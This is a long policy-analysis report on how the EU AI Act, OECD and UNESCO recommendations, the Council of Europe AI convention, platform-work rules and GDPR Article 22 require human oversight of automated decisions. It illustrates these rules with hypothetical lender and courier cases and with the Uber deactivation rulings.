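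The recitals show that the drafters knew the guidelines, and the wording suggests that they used them. The guidelines are much less likely to have caused the EU to regulate at all, because the Commission was already considering the legal framework for AI before the expert group existed. Their influence is clearest in the details of what an overseer should be able to do.

### Real oversight or rubber-stamping?

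Suppose the lender buys a system with a clear dashboard, an override button and a manual that warns about automation bias. It trains its 25 reviewers, authorises them to overturn any refusal and gives them six minutes per file. After a year, they have not overturned a single refusal. The model might be excellent, or the reviewers might have stopped reading the files. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum review time or an expected rate of disagreement, or requires a test of whether the reviewers understood the cases. An authority could argue that people could not oversee the system "effectively", or that the reviewers lacked the "necessary support", but the provider and the lender could each blame the other.

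Manita and Amari (2026) note in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* that the Act does not distinguish meaningful oversight from rubber-stamping, an ambiguity that industry analysts had already pointed out. They compare Article 14 with the rules of LLVM, an open-source software project whose contributors must read and review all AI-generated code before asking others to look at it, and should be able to answer questions about it. Manita and Amari consider these rules more demanding than Article 14, which requires that oversight be possible but does not require overseers to demonstrate understanding.

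Article 26 is a closer match for LLVM's policy than Article 14, because Article 14 governs how a provider designs a system, while LLVM's policy governs the person who uses one. The criticism still applies, because Article 26 also doesn't require anyone to explain a decision to a colleague before it takes effect.

*EU AI Act human oversight*, a web page, offers a reply. It corrects an earlier version, based on the Commission's 2021 proposal, which criticised Article 14 for giving little detail on what overseers must do. The new version cites the five abilities in the adopted Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26, and describes the proposal as less detailed. This answers the complaint about detail better than the one about rubber-stamping, because the lender in the example has provided for all five abilities and its reviewers may still be approving whatever they see.

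A better defence of the drafters is that Article 14 applies to credit scoring, medical devices and face recognition alike, and no single review time or rate of disagreement would make sense for all of them. The European Ombudsman notes that since 1985 the EU has limited such laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. On this view, the solution to rubber-stamping belongs in a standard, which means that a voluntary document will largely determine how demanding the binding law is in practice.

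### How Article 40 gives standards legal weight

The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee in June 2021 that does this work for the AI Act, with experts from industry, academia and society. Once the standard is finished, the EU can publish a reference to it in its Official Journal. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page, authorities must then presume that a high-risk system that conforms to the standard meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them.

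This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider may design its own oversight measures instead of following the standard, but then it has to show that they satisfy Article 14. If it follows the standard, an authority that objects has to show why that was not enough. Most companies will therefore probably prefer to follow the standard, which may become almost compulsory in practice even though it is not law.

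For high-risk systems, the presumption covers only the requirements in one section of the Act, which includes Article 14 but not Article 26. The draft standard on oversight is likewise primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. The lender's provider could therefore gain a presumption that its system allows effective oversight, but the lender would gain none for having competent reviewers with enough time. Rubber-stamping is most likely to begin when reviewers lack that competence or time.

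The draft has been slow to develop. The standards bodies first planned to cover oversight, logging and transparency together in Part 1 of a framework on trustworthy AI. ISS, Serbia's standards body, closed comments on that text in November 2024. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the key AI standards. Oversight and transparency then moved to a separate Part 3, which ISS (2026) registered as a new project in March 2026. By August, when DIN published the draft for comment, its title mentioned only human oversight.

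The comment period has since ended. The draft's clauses on overloaded staff and automation bias come closest to an official answer on rubber-stamping, but they could still change. The draft gives no presumption of conformity until the standards bodies adopt a final version and the Official Journal cites it. A companion standard on quality management is further along, and a Slovenian edition of its draft, dated January 2026, appears in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

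### The 2026 amendment

The missing standards became an argument for delaying the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Under that plan, the date the rules took effect would have depended partly on how quickly a committee finished the standards.

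Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The result, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have taken effect.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
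| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals give several reasons for the delay. Standards, guidance and the Commission's fallback rules were late, and the national authorities that will enforce the Act were set up late. Applying the duties on time would have raised costs more than the legislators thought justified. The standards bodies therefore influenced when the duties apply, although they have no power to make law.

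With fixed dates, another missed deadline for the standard would not automatically delay the duties. Providers would have to comply with Article 14 without a standard to rely on, unless the Commission used its power under Article 41 to adopt "common specifications" as a substitute. Legislators, who have already postponed the duties once, could also do so again.

The amendment also allows the Commission to limit the application of Article 14 and other requirements for some products where sector law already gives equal or better protection. It removes machinery from the direct scope of Article 14 and requires the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. It weakens the Act's general duty on AI literacy, under which companies had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Companies must now only take measures to support that knowledge, without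 guaranteeing any particular level. The separate duty to assign competent overseers to high-risk systems is more demanding than this.

A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A credit-scoring system that first reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. Developers retrain such models regularly, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant design change.

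## The OECD and UNESCO recommendations in treaties and national laws

The AI Act's oversight rules draw on guidelines the EU commissioned, but its definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, uses nearly the same definition in its AI treaty. The OECD's and UNESCO's recommendations on human oversight have had a much less visible effect on legislation than this definition.

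### What a recommendation commits a government to

The OECD's Council, which represents the member governments, can adopt binding decisions or non-binding recommendations. A recommendation is "a political commitment" that the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to implement. Ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) after a group of more than 50 experts had done preparatory work, and the Council revised it in November 2023 and May 2024. It contains the OECD AI Principles, five for everyone involved in AI and five for governments. Non-members can adhere too, as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore have. In June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from the Recommendation, which gave it some standing in countries that have not adhered to it, such as China.

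The OECD regularly asks adherents about their AI policies but imposes no penalties. Twice a year it invites national contact points to report new policies in a structured survey, and by January 2024 its database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. A committee must also report to the OECD Council on how governments are implementing the recommendation, within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that.

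The first such report, by the OECD (2024), put little pressure on adherents. It found "progress by Adherents" on several principles and gave examples from named countries. It addressed its calls for more work, such as monitoring how AI affects jobs, to the adherents as a group.

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. Member states should apply it "on a voluntary basis", by passing laws or taking other measures. All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The United States was not a member at the time. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) lists it among the observers at the negotiations, in which 102 member states took part. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates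 the agreement when it calls the recommendation the only international AI document to rest on consensus among all recognised countries.

UNESCO's constitution requires member states to report on what they have done about its recommendations, but a government that has done little faces no penalty. The AI recommendation asks states to monitor their own policies and lists mechanisms, such as an ethics commission, that they "may wish to consider". UNESCO relies more on help than on pressure. It offers a method for assessing how ready a country is for AI. It also reports that in 2024 it helped 60 member states bring the recommendation into national laws and policies, though this figure does not show how many laws they passed.

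### What the two texts ask for on oversight

In 2019 the OECD recommended safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", without explaining what people should determine. The 2024 revision replaced this with "capacity for human agency and oversight" and added that the safeguards should address misuse and uses the system was not intended for. The EU expert group had used "human agency and oversight" as a heading in 2019, so the OECD may have borrowed the phrase.

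The same revision added that, where appropriate, there should be a safe way to override, repair or decommission an AI system that behaves in unwanted ways or could cause "undue harm". The OECD linked this addition to the debate about humans losing control of AI, a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. The abilities that Article 14 of the AI Act lists for human overseers end with stopping the system and do not include repair or decommissioning.

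The OECD does not define oversight or undue harm, and the new clause does not specify who should override the system. The background notes published with the recommendation mention "human interaction", but the clause does not, so a second piece of software that shuts down the first might satisfy it. The lender with 2,000 applications a day could meet the OECD's standard with almost any of the arrangements described earlier.

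UNESCO's recommendation puts more emphasis on responsibility. It says states should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility can always be attributed to people or to "existing legal entities", which seems to rule out holding an AI system responsible. People may choose to cede control in limited contexts, but an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". This is close to human-in-command, because people decide whether to hand over a task and answer for the result. The lender could comply without human reviewers if its directors took responsibility for every refusal.

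A different passage of the UNESCO recommendation, on transparency, would give the applicants more. Under it, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make their case to a staff member "able to review and correct the decision". The OECD only asks for information that would help people challenge an output.

UNESCO's best-known statement on oversight is that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". Two related passages are less flexible. Under one, "final human determination" should apply where a decision may involve life and death, or where its effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse. Under the other, humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment in health care.

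These passages leave much undefined. "As a rule" implies exceptions, presumably for cases such as emergency braking, but UNESCO lists none. "Difficult to reverse" might cover only surgery and prison sentences, or also a mortgage refusal that keeps a family from buying the house they wanted.

### How the OECD's definition of an AI system spread

UNESCO declined to define AI, arguing that any definition would have to change with the technology. The OECD's definition lasted only four years, which supports this argument. But legislators need a definition to specify which systems a law covers, and the OECD had already written one.

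| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same as OECD, 2023 | Same as OECD, 2023 |
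| Generated content | Not mentioned | Listed among the outputs | Listed among the outputs | Listed among the outputs |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "may influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
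| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Same as OECD, 2023 |

The convention copies the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system almost word for word. The AI Act combines that definition with a phrase about autonomy from the earlier version, which the OECD dropped in 2023. The OECD now mentions autonomy in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ, whereas the Act makes it part of the test for what counts as an AI system, so a developer could argue that software with no autonomy falls outside the law. Adaptiveness is optional under the Act, since a system only "may" have it.

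The OECD's influence on these definitions is well documented. The wording is long and distinctive, and the convention's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) credits the OECD's revised definition. The AI Act's recital on the definition is less specific and refers only to the work of "international organisations".

The timing suggests that the influence was partly mutual, as the OECD may have revised its definition partly to suit the AI Act and the convention. The OECD's Council adopted the new definition on 8 November 2023, after what the OECD calls "a window of opportunity" to update it. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act a month later. The EU takes part in the OECD's work, and many OECD governments were also negotiating the convention.

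The OECD also names the United States among the users of its definition. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 still defines AI using "human-defined objectives" and "real or virtual environments", two phrases from the 2019 version that the OECD has since dropped. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines elements of the 2019 and 2023 versions. It defines AI systems as inferring outputs and being able to adapt, as in the 2023 version, but as influencing "real" environments, as in the 2019 one.

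A definition is easier to copy than a duty because a definition alone doesn't require anyone to do anything. Governments that disagree about how strictly to regulate AI can still agree on what it is, and companies that sell in several markets benefit from a single definition.

### Human oversight in the Council of Europe convention

The first draft of the convention, from June 2022, listed human oversight among its procedural safeguards. By December 2023 the negotiators were considering several options for the preamble. One, in a Council of Europe draft, recognised the need to promote "human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, and privacy and data governance", among other things. These are the first three requirements in the EU expert group's guidelines, in the same order, so the wording almost certainly came from the EU rather than the OECD or UNESCO. The final preamble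 does not include this wording.

Article 8 of the adopted text obliges each party to ensure that adequate transparency and oversight requirements are in place. Amoroso, in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, explains that "oversight" here means supervision by institutions, such as independent audits, review boards or an authority that monitors compliance. The convention does not explicitly require human oversight, in which a person reviews, validates or overrules individual outputs. A yearly audit of the lender might therefore satisfy a national law based on Article 8 even if nobody could overturn a refusal.

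The Explanatory Report still refers to human oversight, but the Council of Europe describes the report as an aid to understanding the convention, not an authoritative interpretation. Amoroso accepts that the report cannot create a legal obligation but thinks the reference is relevant to interpreting the treaty. A lawyer could also rely on the convention's article on human dignity and individual autonomy. That argument would also depend on the non-binding Explanatory Report, which, according to LexBlog, interprets the article to mean that people should have control over the use of AI and its impact on their lives.

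The convention is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe requires five ratifications, at least three of them from its own member states, and then a wait of at least three months. The EU is not a member state, so it does not count towards the three. If the last of the four remaining ratifications came in December 2026, and at least three of the four were from member states, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

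Ratification will change little for companies in the EU. In its declaration, recorded in the Treaty Database, the EU committed to applying the convention's principles to private actors through the AI Act, so Article 14 of the Act will remain the main source of companies' oversight duties. The convention also excludes national defence, as EU Monitor notes, so it does not address UNESCO's concern about machines making life-and-death decisions in the field where they are most likely to do so.

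### Testing the claims of influence

The OECD reported in 2024 that countries had started "codifying OECD AI Principles into binding, AI-specific legislative and regulatory frameworks". The evidence is strong for the definition but much weaker for the principles. Some of the OECD's examples cannot be the result of its recommendation, which dates from 2019. To illustrate progress on transparency, it cited a French law on algorithms used by government and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, both adopted in 2016.

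The dates also make it less likely that Article 14 drew on the OECD or UNESCO recommendations. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, its draft already contained an article on human oversight, while the OECD text referred only to "human determination" and UNESCO had not yet adopted its recommendation.

Even an express citation of the OECD principles can be weak evidence that they shaped a law, as a Canadian bill shows. In 2023 Canada's government published a companion paper to its proposed AI law. According to the OECD, the paper described the bill as aligned with the OECD principles, the EU's proposed AI Act and NIST's risk-management framework. The paper also said that developers would have to design high-impact systems so that the people running them could exercise "meaningful oversight". This requirement is much closer to the EU's proposal, which required a design that lets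 people oversee the system effectively, than to the OECD's text. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

Other governments cited the principles in non-binding texts. For example, the OECD says the United Kingdom and Israel drew on its work for their cross-sector AI principles. The United Kingdom left existing regulators to apply its principles in their own sectors, and Israel also preferred rules for individual sectors to one general law.

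Canada, Israel, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States all adhere to the OECD principles, but none has passed a general national law that imposes binding duties on those who build or use AI. Japan drew on the principles in major government initiatives, yet the survey of twenty jurisdictions described earlier found no binding AI law there. China does not adhere to the principles but has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Whether a country endorses the principles is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will legislate. The same comparison is barely possible for UNESCO's recommendation, because nearly every country adopted it, including those that later passed AI laws and those that did not.

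## Human-in-command in rules on AI at work

The term human-in-command spread mainly through labour policy. Trade unions and advisory bodies were already using it, with several different meanings, when the EU's expert group defined it in 2019. In 2024 the EU adopted binding rules on automated management for people who get their work through apps. Those rules include part of what the unions had called for but do not use the term.

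### The 2017 opinion and the origin of the phrase

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU's institutions. Its members come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil-society groups. On 31 May 2017 it adopted an opinion on AI, on its own initiative, by 159 votes to 3 with 14 abstentions. The opinion, *Artificial intelligence* (2017), recommends a human-in-command approach, in which machines remain machines and people can keep control over them at all times.

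The passages on work use "human-in-command" more narrowly, to describe the individual worker's position. Under these passages, workers should help develop the systems they work with, so that they keep enough autonomy and control and still enjoy their jobs. By that standard, a warehouse worker who must follow a scanner's instructions at every step is not in command, even if a manager could switch the scanner off. The 2019 definition no longer includes this meaning.

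Catelijne Muller, the member of the committee's Workers' Group who drafted the opinion, gave the term a wider meaning in the EESC's press release. She said people should also be in command of "if, when and how AI is used", including which tasks they hand over. The 2019 definition is very close to this, since it includes the power to decide "when and how to use the system". According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller also connected the term to explanation. She thought people should make high-risk decisions themselves and let a machine make others only if a human could explain its reasons.

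The opinion is probably the first official text to apply the phrase to AI. Anderson and Fort link the online uses they found from 2017 to the development of the expert group, but the EESC adopted its opinion a year before the Commission set up that group. The idea is older. Charles Billings of NASA, who wrote *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), argued that humans must be in command of human-machine systems because they are responsible for the outcomes, in a passage quoted in the 2011 blog post *Pitfalls of Automation*. In an aircraft, the pilot, who uses the system, is in command, not the airline's management.

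Unions soon took up the phrase. UNI Global Union, a federation of service-sector unions, included it in a list of ten AI principles that Clarke dates to December 2017. ISSA's *Ethical artificial intelligence* gives the wording as "legal persons retain control over, and responsibility for, these machines". A company is a legal person, so a firm could arguably comply without assigning any individual to supervise the system. IndustriAll Europe (2019), which represents industrial workers, credited the phrase to the EESC and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), and wanted any future regulation of AI to be based on it.

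### The ILO commission and the 2020 agreement

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards. In 2019 the Global Commission on the Future of Work, which the ILO had convened, published *Work for a brighter future*. The report supports a much stricter version of human-in-command, which ensures that "final decisions affecting work are taken by human beings, not algorithms".

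This goes further than the expert group's human-in-the-loop. The commission presumably had hiring, pay and dismissal in mind, but its report doesn't limit this to serious decisions. If a delivery app assigned 10,000 orders a day, each assignment would affect somebody's work, and having a person spend 30 seconds approving each one would take 83 hours a day.

The report also recommended international rules for digital labour platforms, the companies that organise work through apps and websites. The model for these rules was the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which sets minimum rights for seafarers who work across many jurisdictions.

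Employers and unions negotiated the framework agreement on digitalisation from June 2019 to March 2020, according to ETUC's *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022). The employers' groups BusinessEurope, SMEunited and CEEP (for public employers) signed it with ETUC in June 2020. EU-OSHA's *Framework agreement on digitalisation* says the agreement covers workers and employers in all sectors. The agreement is not EU law, and the signatories rely on their national members to carry it out.

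The agreement by the European Social Partners (2020) uses the phrase "human in control" instead of "human-in-command" and calls for guaranteed human control over machines and AI in the workplace. Employers that use AI for recruitment, promotion or dismissal should inform workers, and an affected worker can request human intervention or contest the decision. These are measures for the parties to consider, so an employer that ignores them faces no penalty under the agreement. The agreement's procedural approach brings industrial relations into every stage of introducing a technology, and Senatori (2020) regards this as one of its most promising innovations. The approach depends on a union or works council strong enough to use it, and many couriers don't have one.

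### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The Commission also consulted employers and unions about platform work, but the two sides did not agree to open negotiations. The EU then adopted *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. A directive obliges member states to pass national laws, and companies' duties come from those laws.

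Platforms must oversee how individual decisions by their automated systems affect people, and evaluate these effects at least every two years with workers' representatives involved. They must have enough staff with the "competence, training and authority" to do this, including the authority to override decisions. The AI Act requires the same three qualities of overseers. The directive also bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising overseers for doing their job. This protection matters because frequent overrides may slow the business down or cost it money. If the oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must prevent similar decisions, if necessary by no longer using the system.

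Article 10(5) requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. The article has no exception for emergencies, so a platform that operates at night will need staff at night. The directive's recitals define a restriction broadly enough to include limits on access to work assignments. A platform would therefore also need a human decision to stop sending orders to an account that remains open.

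Like the AI Act, the directive sets no minimum review time, so an employee could confirm 200 suspensions an hour. It requires overseers and the contact people who explain decisions to have competence, training and authority, but does not expressly require this of whoever decides on a suspension.

Article 11 makes this kind of rubber-stamping harder. Anyone affected by an automated or software-supported decision has the right to receive an explanation and discuss it with a contact person. For suspensions, refused payments and similar decisions, the platform must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The person can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

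These rules on automated management also protect self-employed people. But Article 11 excludes anyone who counts as a "business user" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints. A self-employed courier who serves consumers might count as a business user. Article 10(5) would still apply, so a human would have to make any decision to suspend that courier.

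Data-protection authorities can punish breaches of these articles with fines up to the maximum in EU data-protection law, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### National laws and the 2026 ILO convention

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass their national laws. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. About half of the other 24 were debating bills. Four countries met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026).

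About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and those in the 23 countries that missed the directive's deadline must mostly rely on older laws for now. Germany's government had not presented a bill by early November, when Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) wrote *Employees without Employers*, on subcontracting in food delivery. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly. The directive allows subcontracting but requires member states to give people who work through an intermediary the same level of protection as people who contract directly with a platform.

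On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, a treaty on decent work in the platform economy, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. The convention covers pay, safety, social security, employment status and algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. It applies to online tasks such as data labelling as well as to deliveries and taxi rides.

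No government appears to have ratified the convention yet. ILO conventions normally take effect 12 months after the second ratification, and Al-Wahdawi Net's report on the convention (2026) also mentions a 12-month wait. The convention therefore cannot take effect before June 2027. India, Bangladesh and the United States have called for flexibility in applying it, so countries that ratify it may interpret it differently.

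The Global Commission's 2019 report recommended international rules for platforms, and the convention partly fulfils that recommendation. The ILO's governing body put platform work on the conference agenda in 2023, after such work had grown and several national courts had ruled on it, so the report was probably one of several causes of the convention.

### An illustration: software suspends a courier

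Suppose a courier delivers food through an app in a country whose law follows the directive closely. On the evening of Friday 8 January 2027, the software detects logins from two places, infers that she is sharing her account and suspends it. No employee reviews the case, and she loses a weekend's income.

Under the directive, the platform has broken the law even if she was sharing the account, because no human made the decision to suspend her. It could have complied by having the software alert an employee to check the logins, make the decision, and send her written reasons the same day. If she requests a review on Monday 11 January, the platform must reply by 25 January. But if the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting the decision. Read literally, that deadline is 22 January, three days before the reply is due.

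| Text | Legal force | What it requires for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| EESC opinion, 2017 | Voluntary | People can control the system; no specific rule on suspensions |
| Global Commission, 2019 | Voluntary | A person takes the final decision |
| Social partner agreement, 2020 | Voluntary | If she is an employee, she can request human intervention or contest the decision |
| Platform Work Directive, 2024 | Binding through national law | A person decides; written reasons by the day it takes effect; a reply to a review request within two weeks |
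| ILO Convention No. 193, 2026 | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force | Nothing yet |

The expert group's 2019 definition would help her less than the Global Commission's, because the platform's directors could satisfy it by deciding to let software handle suspensions and by monitoring the overall results.

### The dispute over rules for other workplaces

The directive does not protect a warehouse worker whom software selects for dismissal. The AI Act classifies many systems for hiring, dismissing and monitoring workers as high-risk, so from December 2027 employers that use them will need competent overseers. However, it does not require a human to make the decision to dismiss someone. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management that would cover workplaces in general. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*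 page refers to guidance on the subject, which would be voluntary.

Employers and unions both support human-in-command but disagree about whether it requires new law. The EESC reports that in early 2025 it adopted an opinion on "pro-worker AI" by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions. Support had fallen to 55% of votes, including abstentions, from 90% in 2017. The EESC Employers' Group tabled a counter-opinion, which lost by 136 votes to 112. The group used the unions' phrase "human in command" to argue against further legislation, saying that the EU already has a comprehensive legal framework and should fully enforce it so that companies follow the principle. It also argued that AI can raise productivity and improve working conditions.

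The unions argue that a principle without legal force does not protect workers or ensure fair competition. ETUC's *AI – Humans must be in command* states that "ethical principles should be legally binding" and that workers need different rules from consumers. Franca Salis-Madinier, who drafted the 2025 opinion, also wants workers and their representatives closely involved whenever companies introduce AI.

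As the employers say, existing law already covers part of the problem, since EU data-protection law gives people some rights against fully automated decisions. But only platform workers have an explicit EU rule that a human must make any decision to end their work, and only the people who oversee automated systems in platform work have specific protection from retaliation. Better enforcement of existing law would not extend either rule to warehouse work.

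### How much of human-in-command became law

For platform work, the Global Commission's version of human-in-command has become EU law for the most serious decisions, although most member states have yet to implement it. The directive also includes part of the expert group's version, because a platform may have to stop using a harmful system. The EESC's idea that workers should keep control over their work has had less success. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system, and those with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to advise the representatives. But the representatives cannot veto the system, and couriers still have to follow the app's instructions.

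There is little evidence that the voluntary texts caused these rules. The directive does not use the phrase "human-in-command", and its recitals refer instead to court rulings on the employment status of platform workers and present the ban on automated suspensions as an addition to data-protection law. The main employers' organisations had accepted human control as a principle in the 2020 agreement, which may have made the directive easier to defend. But platforms were already using software to suspend people, and the EU would probably have regulated this even without the phrase.

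## Data-protection guidance and the test of meaningful human involvement

The Platform Work Directive's ban on automated suspensions adds to an older rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has restricted decisions that software makes alone. An organisation could try to avoid this restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Europe's data-protection authorities responded with non-binding guidelines, under which a person's involvement counts only if it is meaningful. A Dutch appeal court relied on those guidelines in a 2023 case against Uber, and the United Kingdom has since put the word "meaningful" into a statute.

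### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a "decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The text on GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* page has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

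A person can therefore become involved before or after a decision takes effect, with different legal results. If someone takes a real part in the decision beforehand, Article 22 does not apply. If nobody does, the organisation needs an exception and usually has to offer human intervention afterwards. Involving people only afterwards takes much less staff time. Suppose the lender with 2,000 applications a day refuses 600 of them automatically and one in twenty of those applicants objects. At six minutes per file, staff would spend three hours a day reviewing objections, instead of 200 hours reviewing every application.

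The word "solely" weakens Article 22. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an older article reposted that year, says that Article 22's predecessor in a 1995 directive remained a "dead letter" and predicts much the same for Article 22. It also notes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment, so the rule appears not to cover it.

### How the guidelines define human involvement

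The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of Europe's data-protection authorities, adopted its guidelines in October 2017. It took public comments until 28 November (*Comments by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership*, 2017) and revised the text in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, endorsed the guidelines that year.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Other texts describe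 a similar standard, meaningful human review, in which the reviewer also has the necessary information and training and does not simply accept the system's output.

The draft was slightly stricter. Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* reports that the reviewer was to consider all the available input and output data. A credit model may use hundreds of data fields, so a reviewer with six minutes could not have met that standard. Requiring only "relevant" data leaves room for judgment.

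The Article 29 Working Party interpreted Article 22 as a general prohibition, although the text calls it a "right". On that reading, a lender that refused applicants automatically would break the law unless one of the article's exceptions applied, even if no applicant complained. The Working Party also recommended that organisations record how far people are involved in a decision, and at what stage, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

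The guidelines do not bind courts. But the authorities that wrote them can also investigate and fine companies, so a company that ignores the guidelines risks a penalty long before a judge sees the case.

The guidelines are less helpful on proof. A refused applicant cannot find out whether the lender's reviewers have any influence on the results, because only the lender knows how its staff work.

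### The Uber and Ola rulings

The outcome of the best-known case depended on proof. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola sued in Amsterdam with the support of a drivers' union. In March 2021 the district court largely rejected their claims but ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned most of the district court's findings in three linked judgments.

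One judgment concerned four drivers, three from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal, whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that people had made these decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company said its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required the team to examine other facts as well as the software's findings.

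On paper, that process might well satisfy the guidelines, but the court found that the human review in three of the four cases was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, reports several reasons. Uber's own privacy statement described deactivating users for fraud as an automated decision. The messages to the drivers were very general and mentioned no specific conduct. The court also took into account that the risk team worked in Kraków, Poland. Uber had not contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond, and it did not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome.

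The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, which was enough to make real human intervention plausible.

*Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Hiessl, 2022) reports that the appeal court cited the guidelines when it held that the people involved must be sufficiently qualified, informed and competent to take a decision that considers all relevant sources of information. It was the only Dutch court in the case to define its criteria for meaningful involvement. It also held that the drivers only had to present a plausible initial case, for example by showing that nobody had heard their side, and that Uber then had to rebut it. This rule on the burden of proof came from Dutch procedural law. It may have helped the drivers more than the definition did, because without it they would have had to prove what happened inside an office they had never seen.

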